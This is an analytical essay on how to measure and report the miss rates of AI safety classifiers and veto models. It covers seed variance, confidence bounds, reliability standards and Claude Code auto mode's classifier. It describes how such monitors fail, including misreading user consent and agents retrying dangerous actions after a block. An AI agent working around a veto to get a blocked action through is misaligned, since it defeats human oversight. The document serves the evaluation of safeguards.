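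Catastrophic misses are far more harmful than false alarms. Three models can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and each pattern can lead to a block or not, so there are 256 possible rules for combining the verdicts. Picking the rule that performs best on one validation set introduces the same selection bias as picking the best seed that way.

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false block, the developer should block any pattern in which more than about one case in 10,000 is dangerous. Suppose a pattern occurs 500 times in the validation data and none of those cases is dangerous. The true share of dangerous cases could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 times the cutoff, so 500 cases are too few to justify letting that pattern through.

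## What is reported about seeds now, and what should be?

Outsiders can judge a classifier only from what its developer publishes, whether the developer keeps one run or combines several. Publications on safety classifiers usually give an average F1 or a single score. They rarely give the number of misses in each run, which would distinguish the invented recipe A from recipe B.

### Papers on guard models

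Three recent guard models have published F1 scores averaged over three seeds. For two of them, ARBITER and LR-GUARD, Islam and colleagues give the standard deviations in appendices. *RealGuard* (2026) presents guard models that reason without writing out their reasoning. The largest, with eight billion parameters, has an F1 of 84.91 ± 0.12, averaged over three safety tasks and three seeds.

This format often covers only the headline F1. Islam and colleagues report LR-GUARD's miss rates and its scores for each type of harm for only one seed. The scores by harm type come closest to separating severe misses from mild ones. The F1 for cyberattacks is 98.95, which a model would get by catching 47 attacks and making one error. If that error was a miss, the miss rate is 1 in 48, with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 11%. Readers can't tell whether the other two seeds had no misses or five.

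Comparisons between versions of a model often rest on one run each. Islam and colleagues removed parts of ARBITER's training method one at a time to see which mattered. On one pairing of training and test data, the full version scored 80.06 and the best reduced version 77.55, a lead of 2.5 points. But the full version averaged 78.86 over three seeds on the same pairing, which would cut the lead to 1.3. If the run that scored 80.06 was one of the three, the published standard deviation implies that the others scored about 78.6 and 78.0. The reduced versions might also have scored differently with other seeds, so the true lead could be larger or smaller.

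*RealGuard* describes the runs in its comparisons as "representative". Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the representative run had the highest F1 of the three seeds for the largest model and the lowest F1 for the smallest model. This pattern doesn't suggest cherry-picking, but readers can't tell from the word "representative" where in the range a run fell.

Some papers give error bars that measure variation from a source other than retraining. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reports standard deviations of F1 between 0.001 and 0.007 on safety benchmarks. These measure variation across four sets of answers from the same trained model, so they reflect the sampling seed.

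*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares small classifiers using bootstrap intervals and McNemar's test, which considers only the cases that exactly one of two models gets right. LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees one after another, was right on 108 cases that a random forest got wrong, and the reverse happened 31 times. This is strong evidence that the trained LightGBM model was better than the trained forest. But a random forest is built using random choices, and the test can't show how a forest with another seed would have done. The researchers cite the result to support leaving random forests out of their production pipeline.

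A paper can also rely on one run and be open about it. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which studies an image classifier and not a guard model, reports 708 errors on 10,000 test images. It names its only training seed and points out the lack of other seeds wherever a comparison is close. The researchers froze the classifier and its decision rules before using the test images. They also recorded a hash of the checkpoint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Readers can use the error count to calculate a 95% interval of 6.6% to 7.6% for this checkpoint's error rate, and use the hash to check that they have the same model. The paper concedes that the saved files can't fully prove that the researchers worked in this order.

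### Developers' reports on one classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. One version refused over 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so at most 284 succeeded. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

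They report how they selected thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They tried combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within set limits on false blocks. This rule is more informative to outsiders than the threshold values would be, because a score of 0.7 has no meaning outside the model that produced it. However, the 5,681 held-out attempts are a subset of the jailbreak dataset, so the 95% is slightly too high if the search for thresholds used the whole dataset.

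The error bars on these results come from a binomial formula that assumes independent attempts, but the attempts were all variants of ten questions about chemical weapons. If each question had 568 variants and verdicts on the same question had a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be 6.7 and the interval should be 2.6 times as wide. Even the wider interval would not account for variation from retraining the classifier.

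Sharma and colleagues report changes made after testing more clearly than most papers do. People spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers then changed the base model, the thresholds and the training data. A sample of those attacks succeeded less often against an improved version, but the researchers warn that the attackers had not targeted that version.

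OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models that label content according to a policy the user supplies. It gives only accuracy and F1 for this task. On an older moderation test, both models had an F1 of 82.9%. That score is compatible with any miss rate from 0% to 29%, depending on the number of false blocks. An internal model scored 82.8%, and OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. That is very likely correct, but readers can't check it without the size of the test set. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than these models.

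| System | Errors | Number of cases | Threshold | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | Miss rates, apparently from one run | Public test sets | None, since the model writes a label | Mean and standard deviation of F1 |
| LR-GUARD | Miss rates for one seed | Public test sets | None, since the model writes a label | Mean and standard deviation of F1 |
| RealGuard | F1 in the main results | Given | None, since the model writes a label | Mean and standard deviation of F1 |
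| ShiftGuard | 708 | 10,000 | Chosen on separate data | None, as the paper states |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Under 5% | 5,681 | Selection rule | None with the headline results |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Accuracy and F1 only | Not given | Not given | None |

### What the norms ask for

Researchers have asked for better reporting for years. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) measured how results changed with the choice of data, starting weights and training settings, and recommended varying as many of these as possible, not just the starting weights. For experiments with only a handful of runs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) recommended bootstrap intervals and plots of the whole distribution of scores in place of single averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller,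 2024) treated test questions as a sample from a larger population and recommended standard errors that allow for related questions. Miller's method suits a finished model but doesn't measure how results would change if the model were trained again.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to fill in a checklist. Recht (2025) traces in *standard error of what now* how the checklist's question about error bars grew. In 2023 the question gave repeated runs with different seeds as an example, and in 2024 the guidelines began asking authors to state which sources of variation the bars capture. The 2026 checklist also asks whether the bars are standard deviations or standard errors, and warns against symmetric bars that imply negative error rates. Another item asks authors to disclose whether the project used more computing than the published experiments did, for instance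 on failed runs.

Authors can follow these rules without reporting how results vary across seeds. They can answer "No" if error bars would take too much computing, or "Yes" after resampling the test cases of a single trained model, provided they explain what they did. The checklist also applies to conference papers, not to developers' reports on their products.

Recht is sceptical of the longer rules, which he calls "statistics creep", but he accepts that it is worth checking whether a result is stable. He gives training a neural network for classification as an example of a stable result. Average accuracy is often stable, but a handful of severe misses is not.

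### Do runs vary more than test sets?

Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, compared variation from seeds with variation from the test sample. They trained text classifiers with 100 seeds each and separately resampled the test results 100 times. Traditional methods barely changed with the seed. For transformers, the standard deviation of F1 across seeds was above 0.075 in 9 of 11 combinations of model and task, while resampling gave at most 0.017. Papers in the field have treated differences below 0.02 as improvements.

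Some of these transformers had probably failed to train. On one task, the resampled results for RoBERTa had an accuracy of 0.67, a precision of 0.34 and a recall of exactly 0.50, which is what a model would score by giving every statement the same label. Yuan and Zobel didn't tune the models, and argue that this would be a flaw only if it were reasonable to choose a seed after seeing validation or test results. But a developer can also make training more stable without choosing a seed, by adjusting the learning rate. The variation they found is therefore a poor guide to how much a carefully trained guard model would vary.

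Kirouane and Petrocheilos found late in their Greek fine-tuning project that changing the seed moved their score more than any of their other changes had. By then they had built five more training sets to improve a disappointing score. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per version to confirm their largest effect and about 40 to confirm a smaller one, both more than they had the resources to run.

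Training sometimes adds no more variation than the choice of test cases. Jordan's well-trained image classifiers hardly differed in true accuracy, and Hoque and Hossain found no sign of real differences between their runs. So a developer has to measure both kinds of variation for each training recipe.

There is less evidence on how often papers follow the norms, and the two accounts here are informed impressions rather than counts of papers. Yuan and Zobel observe that papers rarely acknowledge training instability, and even more rarely test or report it. *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction* (Patel, 2026) describes single-run results as typical of that field.

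### Does a developer who ships one checkpoint need to report the others?

Suppose a developer freezes one checkpoint, tests it on fresh cases and deploys it unchanged. The developer can argue that other seeds are irrelevant because users will never encounter the checkpoints trained from them.

This is right for a claim about that checkpoint. A clean test on 2,000 independent cases supports an upper bound of 0.15% on its miss rate, even if the recipe's other runs would have missed 200 of them. The bound holds only if the cases are fresh and the deployed version matches the tested one in every respect, including its threshold. If the developer tried ten runs on the same cases and kept a clean one, readers need to know, because the bound rises to 0.26%.

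A claim about a training method is different, because it concerns runs that nobody has trained yet. *RealGuard* argues that its training method improves on that of GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model that writes out its reasoning. It reports three seeds for its own models but one score for each published GuardReasoner checkpoint. These results can show that the new method tends to beat those checkpoints, but not by how much it beats GuardReasoner's method, which might have produced better or worse checkpoints with other seeds.

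How often a recipe produces bad checkpoints also matters when developers retrain regularly. Sharma and colleagues present easy updating as an advantage of their system. When a new threat appears, the developer edits a set of written rules, generates new training examples from them and trains new classifiers. If a fifth of runs were bad, as in the invented recipe A, a developer who retrained every month would get two or three bad checkpoints a year.

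A full test on 2,000 cases would catch nearly all bad checkpoints. A checkpoint with a true miss rate of 0.6%, the rate observed in run 8, has almost no chance of passing it without a miss. A developer who always runs the full test therefore needs the distribution of miss rates across seeds mainly to plan for failed retrainings. But an urgent update might get only a quick test on 200 cases, and the same checkpoint would pass that without a miss 30% of the time. The developer would then be relying on the training recipe to produce good runs.

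The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since one is about a checkpoint and the other about a recipe. A developer who trains only once and never retrains has no duty to do nine more runs just for a report, but one who has already done ten can publish the other nine counts with little extra work, so readers can see how much choice there was.

### Why a mean and standard deviation mislead

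Suppose four runs have 0, 0, 1 and 12 misses. The mean is 3.25 and the standard deviation is 5.85, so a paper might print 3.25 ± 5.85. That range, from −2.6 to 9.1, includes impossible negative counts and excludes the run with 12 misses. None of the four runs had between 2 and 11 misses, although much of the range falls there. For all ten runs of recipe A, the figure would be 2.4 ± 4.0. That range ends at 6.4, so it includes all eight good runs and excludes both bad ones.

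The figure also depends heavily on whether the sample includes a bad run. Without the run that had twelve misses, the other three would give 0.33 ± 0.58, and the recipe would look safe and stable.

Patel saw the same pattern in networks that predict where road crashes will happen. One design choice reduced accuracy by about six points with four of the five seeds, but with the fifth the network did little better than guessing. Patel argues that an average misdescribes such results and that the share of failed runs is more informative. With one failure in five runs, however, the 95% interval for that share is 0.5% to 72%, so readers also need the number of runs. Listing every run's result, as in "0, 0, 1, 12", takes no more space than a mean and standard deviation.

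### A minimum report

The table fills in a minimum report for recipe A. Every entry is invented or follows from the invented counts.

| Item | Entry for recipe A |
|---|---|
| Test cases | 2,000 dangerous and 2,000 acceptable, the same for every run |
| Misses in runs 1 to 10 | 0, 1, 0, 7, 2, 0, 1, 12, 0, 1 |
| Threshold and false blocks | 0.5 for every run, with 20 false blocks in each (1%) |
| Choice of the shipped run | Run 1, picked at random from the four runs with no misses on these cases |
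| Miss rate of the shipped checkpoint | 0 to 0.26%, at 95% confidence, allowing for the choice among ten runs |
| Future runs | At 95% confidence, at least 74% would have twelve misses or fewer on these cases |
| Cases that every run missed | None |
| Changes after testing | None to the weights, number format, threshold or surrounding software |

If the developer then tested run 1 on fresh cases, or stored its weights with fewer bits, the report should include that too. The limits in the table assume independent cases, so the description of the test set should give the number of templates or original attacks the cases came from.

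A developer with only one run can still fill in most of the table. But the entry for future runs would be of little use, because a single run supports a claim about only 5% of future runs at the same confidence.

Counting the cases that every run missed usually requires records of individual cases. A developer may have good reason not to publish the cases themselves, since attackers could use them. A list of case numbers with the runs that missed each one would not reveal what the cases contain, and outsiders could use it to calculate the overlap and check the intervals.

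## How much evidence should be required before a veto model is deployed?

The evidence a veto model needs depends on how much harm its misses would do. A developer can estimate the harm with one multiplication:

expected harm = number of actions × share that are dangerous × miss rate × cost of a miss

Suppose the agent in the invented example takes 10 million actions a year, one in 10,000 of them is dangerous, and each miss costs $1 million. There are then 1,000 dangerous actions a year for the veto model to catch.

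| Miss rate used (invented) | Rate | Expected misses a year | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A's pooled rate | 0.12% | 1.2 | $1.2 million |
| Run 1's upper bound, after a clean test on fresh cases | 0.15% | 1.5 | $1.5 million |
| Run 1's upper bound, if the developer chose it from ten runs on the same cases | 0.26% | 2.6 | $2.6 million |
| Run 8's observed rate | 0.60% | 6 | $6 million |
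| No veto model | 100% | 1,000 | $1 billion |

The upper bounds are cautious. Under the beta-binomial fit, run 1 would average only 0.18 misses a year.

Recipes A and B have the same expected harm if the developer deploys a random run, but A's harm is concentrated in a few bad runs. Under the fitted distribution, a random run of A has a 44% chance of at least one miss in the year and a 7% chance of five or more. If every run of B has a true miss rate of 0.12%, a run of B has a 70% chance of at least one miss and a 0.8% chance of five or more. A company that could survive one miss but not five should prefer B.

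The cost of a miss may be the least certain factor in estimating expected harm. If 99 out of 100 misses cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. A developer who had seen only the ordinary misses would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about 11, even with a precise estimate of the miss rate.

The same calculation can show how many test cases are needed to meet a chosen limit on misses. If the operator will tolerate an average of 0.1 severe misses a year across 1,000 cases, the miss rate must be at most 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01%. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 29,956 test cases without a miss, about fifteen times as many as the hypothetical test set contains.

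### What stands behind the veto model?

That figure applies when the veto model is the only barrier. If other safeguards stop a share g of the actions it misses, the requirement is weaker:

tolerable miss rate = tolerable misses ÷ [dangerous actions × (1 − g)]

If the other safeguards stop 90% of the dangerous actions that the veto model misses (g = 90%), the tolerable miss rate for the veto model is 0.1%, and 2,995 test cases without a miss are enough. But g has to be measured on the veto model's misses. It may be far below the share of all dangerous actions that the other safeguards stop, because they may miss many of the same actions as the veto model.

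British regulators relied on a backup system when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the 1990s, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The software that shut down the reactor was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant concluded that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software had a simpler hardware backup. Testing after licensing supported this weaker claim.

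If the veto model replaces human approval, its miss rate should be compared with the share of dangerous actions that people would have approved. In an experiment for Anthropic, testers approved 86% of them. Blocking two dangerous actions in a row would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model misses fewer than 86%. A model that missed half of all dangerous actions could pass a modest test against this standard, yet it would let through 500 of the 1,000 in the invented example.

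### Anthropic's decision on auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a long prompt specifying what to block. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, leaning towards blocking. If that verdict is "block", the model reasons about the action and decides again.

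| Test set | Measure | First verdict only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% corresponds to about nine misses in 52, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 8% to 30%. The synthetic cases give a narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but they cover only one kind of danger, and generated cases may resemble one another. The 52 real actions include only those that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so they leave out overreaching actions that nobody noticed.

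In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might have asked for a "clean-up" of some proposed code changes without agreeing to overwrite the project's history. Changes to the prompt didn't fix this without unacceptable drawbacks.

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. At the base rate in the invented example, it would prevent about 810,000 false blocks a year and add about 104 misses. That is a good trade only if a miss is less than about 7,800 times as bad as a false block. This may well be true for ordinary overreach, but for catastrophic actions, a developer might do better to act on the first stage's verdict.

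The agent can also try again after a block. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row. If the agent made three dangerous attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one succeeded. Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer path instead of working around the block, but the number of dangerous actions still depends on the veto because a block can lead to another attempt.

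Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that the study was measuring their response to that command. The table is calculated from the published totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
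|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second layer. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16.

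The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Real users approve 97% of requests, but most requests are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove they are careless. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 results are much weaker evidence about auto mode's miss rate than results from 1,053 different commands would be.

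Two other comparisons are less informative. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. In a commissioned test of hidden malicious instructions, no attack succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded, so the attacks were too weak to show how much the classifier helped.

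The evidence supports replacing habitual clicking with auto mode. At the study's rates, auto mode would miss about 110 of every 1,000 dangerous actions, while people would miss about 864. Auto mode would do more total harm only if it led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions. That seems unlikely from the published figures, since business users in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

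The evidence doesn't support giving auto mode sole authority over catastrophic actions, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode became the default on some plans in August and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

### When updates play the part of the seed

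Auto mode's classifier has no separate training run, so Anthropic can't retrain it with ten seeds to see how much its misses vary. Changes to the underlying model, the prompt and the information the classifier receives can still change what it misses. Unlike seeds, these updates aren't random draws from one distribution, so past updates are a poor guide to how much the next one will change the misses.

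An update can lower a classifier's overall miss rate and still introduce new misses. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old miss rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, nearly a quarter of the new version's misses on those attacks were ones the old version had caught.

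Replacing the underlying model can have a much larger effect. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports results for five language models on the same task of flagging stand-ins for dangerous toxins. Excluding refusals, detection ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 78% for DeepSeek-v4-flash.

The miss rate also depends on how the system treats refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 29 of the dangerous cases and missed 18 of them, a miss rate of 62%. If it received the same 100 cases as the models that judged them all, and the system blocked every case it refused to judge, its miss rate would be 18%.

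Users can also change auto mode by editing its list of trusted systems, its block rules and its exceptions. Each configuration is in effect a different veto model, and the published error rates describe only the one Anthropic tested.

### Three standards for "safe enough"

Anthropic compared auto mode with the present alternative. This standard is practical because refusing a better system prolongs the harm from the worse one. But the result depends on which alternative is used. Auto mode looks very good compared with a tired user who clicks "approve", though Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

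An absolute standard sets a maximum failure rate. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For systems that act only on rare demands, the limits are:

| Level | Failure probability per demand must be below | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

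The hypothetical operator's limit of 0.01% is equivalent to level 4. All ten runs of recipe A, including run 8, have one-sided upper bounds between 0.1% and 1%, so they would all qualify for level 2 but not level 3. The levels are too broad to separate A's good runs from its bad ones.

However, a veto model that meets 1,000 dangerous actions a year falls under IEC 61508's hourly limits, which apply to systems that face more than one demand a year. Even level 1, the least strict, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. At recipe A's pooled rate, the veto model would have 1.2 failures a year (8,760 hours), about 14 times the limit. Using the table of failures per demand would make it look much safer.

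Bishop and colleagues point out that the standard also gives no guidance on how confident anyone must be that a system meets its level, although it recommends more demanding development practices at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that engineers still don't agree on what following those practices proves about a system's reliability.

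A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry introduced the formal version in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the idea to advanced AI. Developers identify what could cause harm, reduce each risk, record what remains and name someone who accepts it. A principle used in British regulation requires them to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

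Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for concentrating on tests just before deployment. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. A safety case for a veto model would cover what a miss rate leaves out, such as where the test cases came from, who checked the labels and what happens after an update.

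A safety case can also become paperwork to justify a decision already made, but including a numerical limit makes that harder. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) likewise asks developers to state explicitly what they claim about a system.

### Why testing alone cannot prove extreme reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

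Fixing bugs as they appear is too slow a way to reach the required reliability. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate of improvement in six real programs and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time T without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t is then

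T ÷ (T + t)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. For a veto model, the same calculation can count dangerous cases instead of hours. If the model has caught all of 2,000 dangerous cases, it has a two-in-three chance of catching all of the next 1,000, which is the number expected in a year in the hypothetical example.

The observer needs a strong reason from outside the test to believe in much higher reliability. A good development record helps only a little. If ten products of a method have all succeeded and the observer had no prior opinion about the method, the chance that the next one will succeed is 11 in 12.

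Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. For a program with one input a day and a test time of a tenth of a second, their expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Veto models are close to this exception. At a tenth of a second per case, testing three million cases, enough to bound the miss rate at one in a million, would take three and a half days.

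Finding three million distinct, correctly labelled cases is the harder part. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that, for software in general, the length of a test came to matter less than whether the test and its verdicts could be trusted as computers became faster. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Kaur's boundary similarly depends on the testing budget.

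IEC 61508 contains the same tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing at level 4, while another acknowledges that extreme reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Another approach is to design the whole system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

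### Adding prior evidence without assuming too much

Bayesian inference can combine test results with other evidence, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible miss rate, and few people could justify such a detailed prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partly specified prior and uses the least favourable full prior consistent with it.

Bishop and colleagues show how severe this can be before any testing. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is below one in 100,000. It may seem safe to treat the rate as one in 1,000. But the engineer has said nothing about the other 1%, so in the worst case the system would then fail every time. If x is the doubt and y is the claimed rate, the highest possible probability of failure on the next demand is

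x + y − xy

This is about 1% here, ten times the supposedly cautious figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

Test results then rule out the most extreme possibilities. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give a basic version of the method. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the miss rate is at most ε, and let b be the highest tolerable rate. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at ε and the rest just above b. After n clean cases, the lowest confidence that the rate is below b is

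θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

In one example, the assessor is 75% sure that the rate is at most 0.001% and needs to show that it is below 0.01%. The conservative method gives 95% confidence after about 20,500 clean cases, compared with 29,956 for the ordinary test. If the prior confidence were below about 56%, however, the conservative method would need more cases than the ordinary test.

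In the distribution fitted to hypothetical recipe A, only about 10% of runs have an error rate at or below 0.001%. Starting from that 10%, the developer would need about 57,000 clean cases. A record of runs can strengthen the case for a checkpoint, but this one mostly shows that the recipe rarely produces a good enough checkpoint.

The method assumes independent cases, a realistic test, correct labels and a checkpoint that doesn't change. Salako and Zhao show what happens when the assessor doubts independence. Suppose the assessor sees a 5% chance that the cases are positively correlated, as near-duplicates would be. In the worst case, a model that blocks the first case blocks all the others too, even if its true miss rate is intolerable.

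Starting from the same 75% prior, confidence that the rate is below 0.01% then peaks at about 90% after around 35,000 clean cases. It falls to 43% by 300,000, because such a long clean record increasingly suggests a faulty test rather than a good model. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds the same pattern with more detailed priors. The practical response is to investigate the test itself, for example by checking for duplicates and planting known errors.

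Under this method, failures also increase the number of cases required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many cases are needed to show a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 4,602 cases without failure. When the assessor kept only two points of that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the requirement rose to 46,861 cases with no failures, 52,320 with one and 75,760 with two. If the assessor has stated too little about the possible failure rates, no amount of later success can support any claim after a single failure.

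### A proposed rule in three stages

A staged rule follows from three premises. The operator sets a limit on expected severe misses before testing. The developer uses the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, not the observed rate. Another safeguard counts only if someone has measured how many of the veto model's misses it catches. The numbers below use an invented limit of 0.1 expected severe misses among 1,000 dangerous actions.

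| Authority | Other safeguards | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Existing approval continues unchanged | A test showing useful detection, and checks that people haven't become less careful |
| Blocking, with people reviewing what it allows | Reviewers catch at least 90% of its misses | 3,688 clean cases, and 36 planted misses that reviewers all catch |
| Sole authority | None | 29,956 clean cases |

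At the advice stage, the model hasn't replaced any safeguard, so the limit implies no particular miss rate. The danger is that people start to rely on the model. The operator can check for this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions before and after introducing it, as Anthropic's study did with its testers. This stage also produces realistic test cases, though slowly. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting 3,000 dangerous actions takes about 30 million actions.

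For the second stage, people must review actions the model allows as well as those it blocks. The two numbers in the table split the 5% error allowance equally between the model and the reviewers. If the chosen checkpoint has no known misses, the developer can plant cases that other runs missed, such as the twelve from run 8, though reviewers may find these easier to catch than the checkpoint's own misses.

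Reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's study would barely reduce the amount of evidence required. If they catch only 5% of the model's misses, the model needs about 28,500 clean cases, nearly as many as if it had sole authority.

A developer with less evidence can still give the model sole authority over a smaller number of actions. A test on 2,000 fresh cases with no misses supports an upper bound of 0.15% on the miss rate, which keeps expected misses within the limit for up to about 670,000 actions a year. Covering ten times as many actions would require ten times as many test cases, again with no misses. The operator can also exclude the most severe actions, such as deleting a production database, from the model's authority.

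A change to the system can invalidate the evidence:

| Change | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| New training seed, training data or base model | Repeat the full test |
| New prompt, block rules or information for the classifier | Repeat the full test |
| Fewer bits per weight, or new serving software | Repeat the full test and compare scores |
| Higher threshold | Repeat the full test, because misses may increase |
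| Lower threshold | Retest false blocks only, because misses can't increase |
| New tools, users or methods of attack | Test fresh cases from the new distribution |
| More traffic, or the loss of another safeguard | Recalculate expected harm, and reduce the model's authority if it exceeds the limit |

Old test cases can be reused if they played no part in changing the model. A developer who keeps retraining until a version passes must also tighten the limit for each attempt. Even small repairs need a full test, since Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no bound on how much a bad fix can reduce reliability.

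### Objections to the rule

Strict requirements can cause harm by delaying a better system. If people miss 864 of 1,000 dangerous actions and a model misses 110, each year spent collecting more evidence lets through about 750 more of every 1,000 dangerous actions. This is a strong objection where the existing review is poor. The operator could address it with a temporary exception that lets the model replace a safeguard if it does clearly better on the same cases, as long as traffic stays limited and any careful review of severe actions continues. Auto mode would qualify for that exception, but not for sole authority over catastrophic actions.

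A developer also may not know within a factor of ten how many actions are dangerous, and attackers can raise the number at will. The amount of evidence required changes in proportion to this number, so calculating it to five digits can give a false impression of precision. If the developer writes down the assumed number, the operator can at least notice when real traffic exceeds it.

Developers may not be able to find 30,000 distinct catastrophic cases, and they might fill the test with near-duplicates to reach the required number, which would weaken the evidence. Counting each group of related cases once would prevent this, but many models would then never qualify for sole authority. That may be the right result for severe actions, and it gives developers a reason to add backups and other safeguards that reduce the harm from a miss.

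Frequent updates make full retesting a burden. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* checked version 2.1.246 of Claude Code in late August and version 2.1.322 eleven weeks later, or about one version number a day. Most releases probably leave the classifier alone, and rerunning stored cases mostly takes computing time. But a developer who edits the prompt in response to each failed test will soon need new cases, which people have to write and label.

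A limit of 0.1 expected misses per year is reasonable for losses a company can absorb, but it would still allow a 10% chance each year of a loss it can't. In that case, how much risk is acceptable is as much a political question as a technical one, as Littlewood and Strigini argue, and the people who would bear the loss may not be the ones who set the limit.
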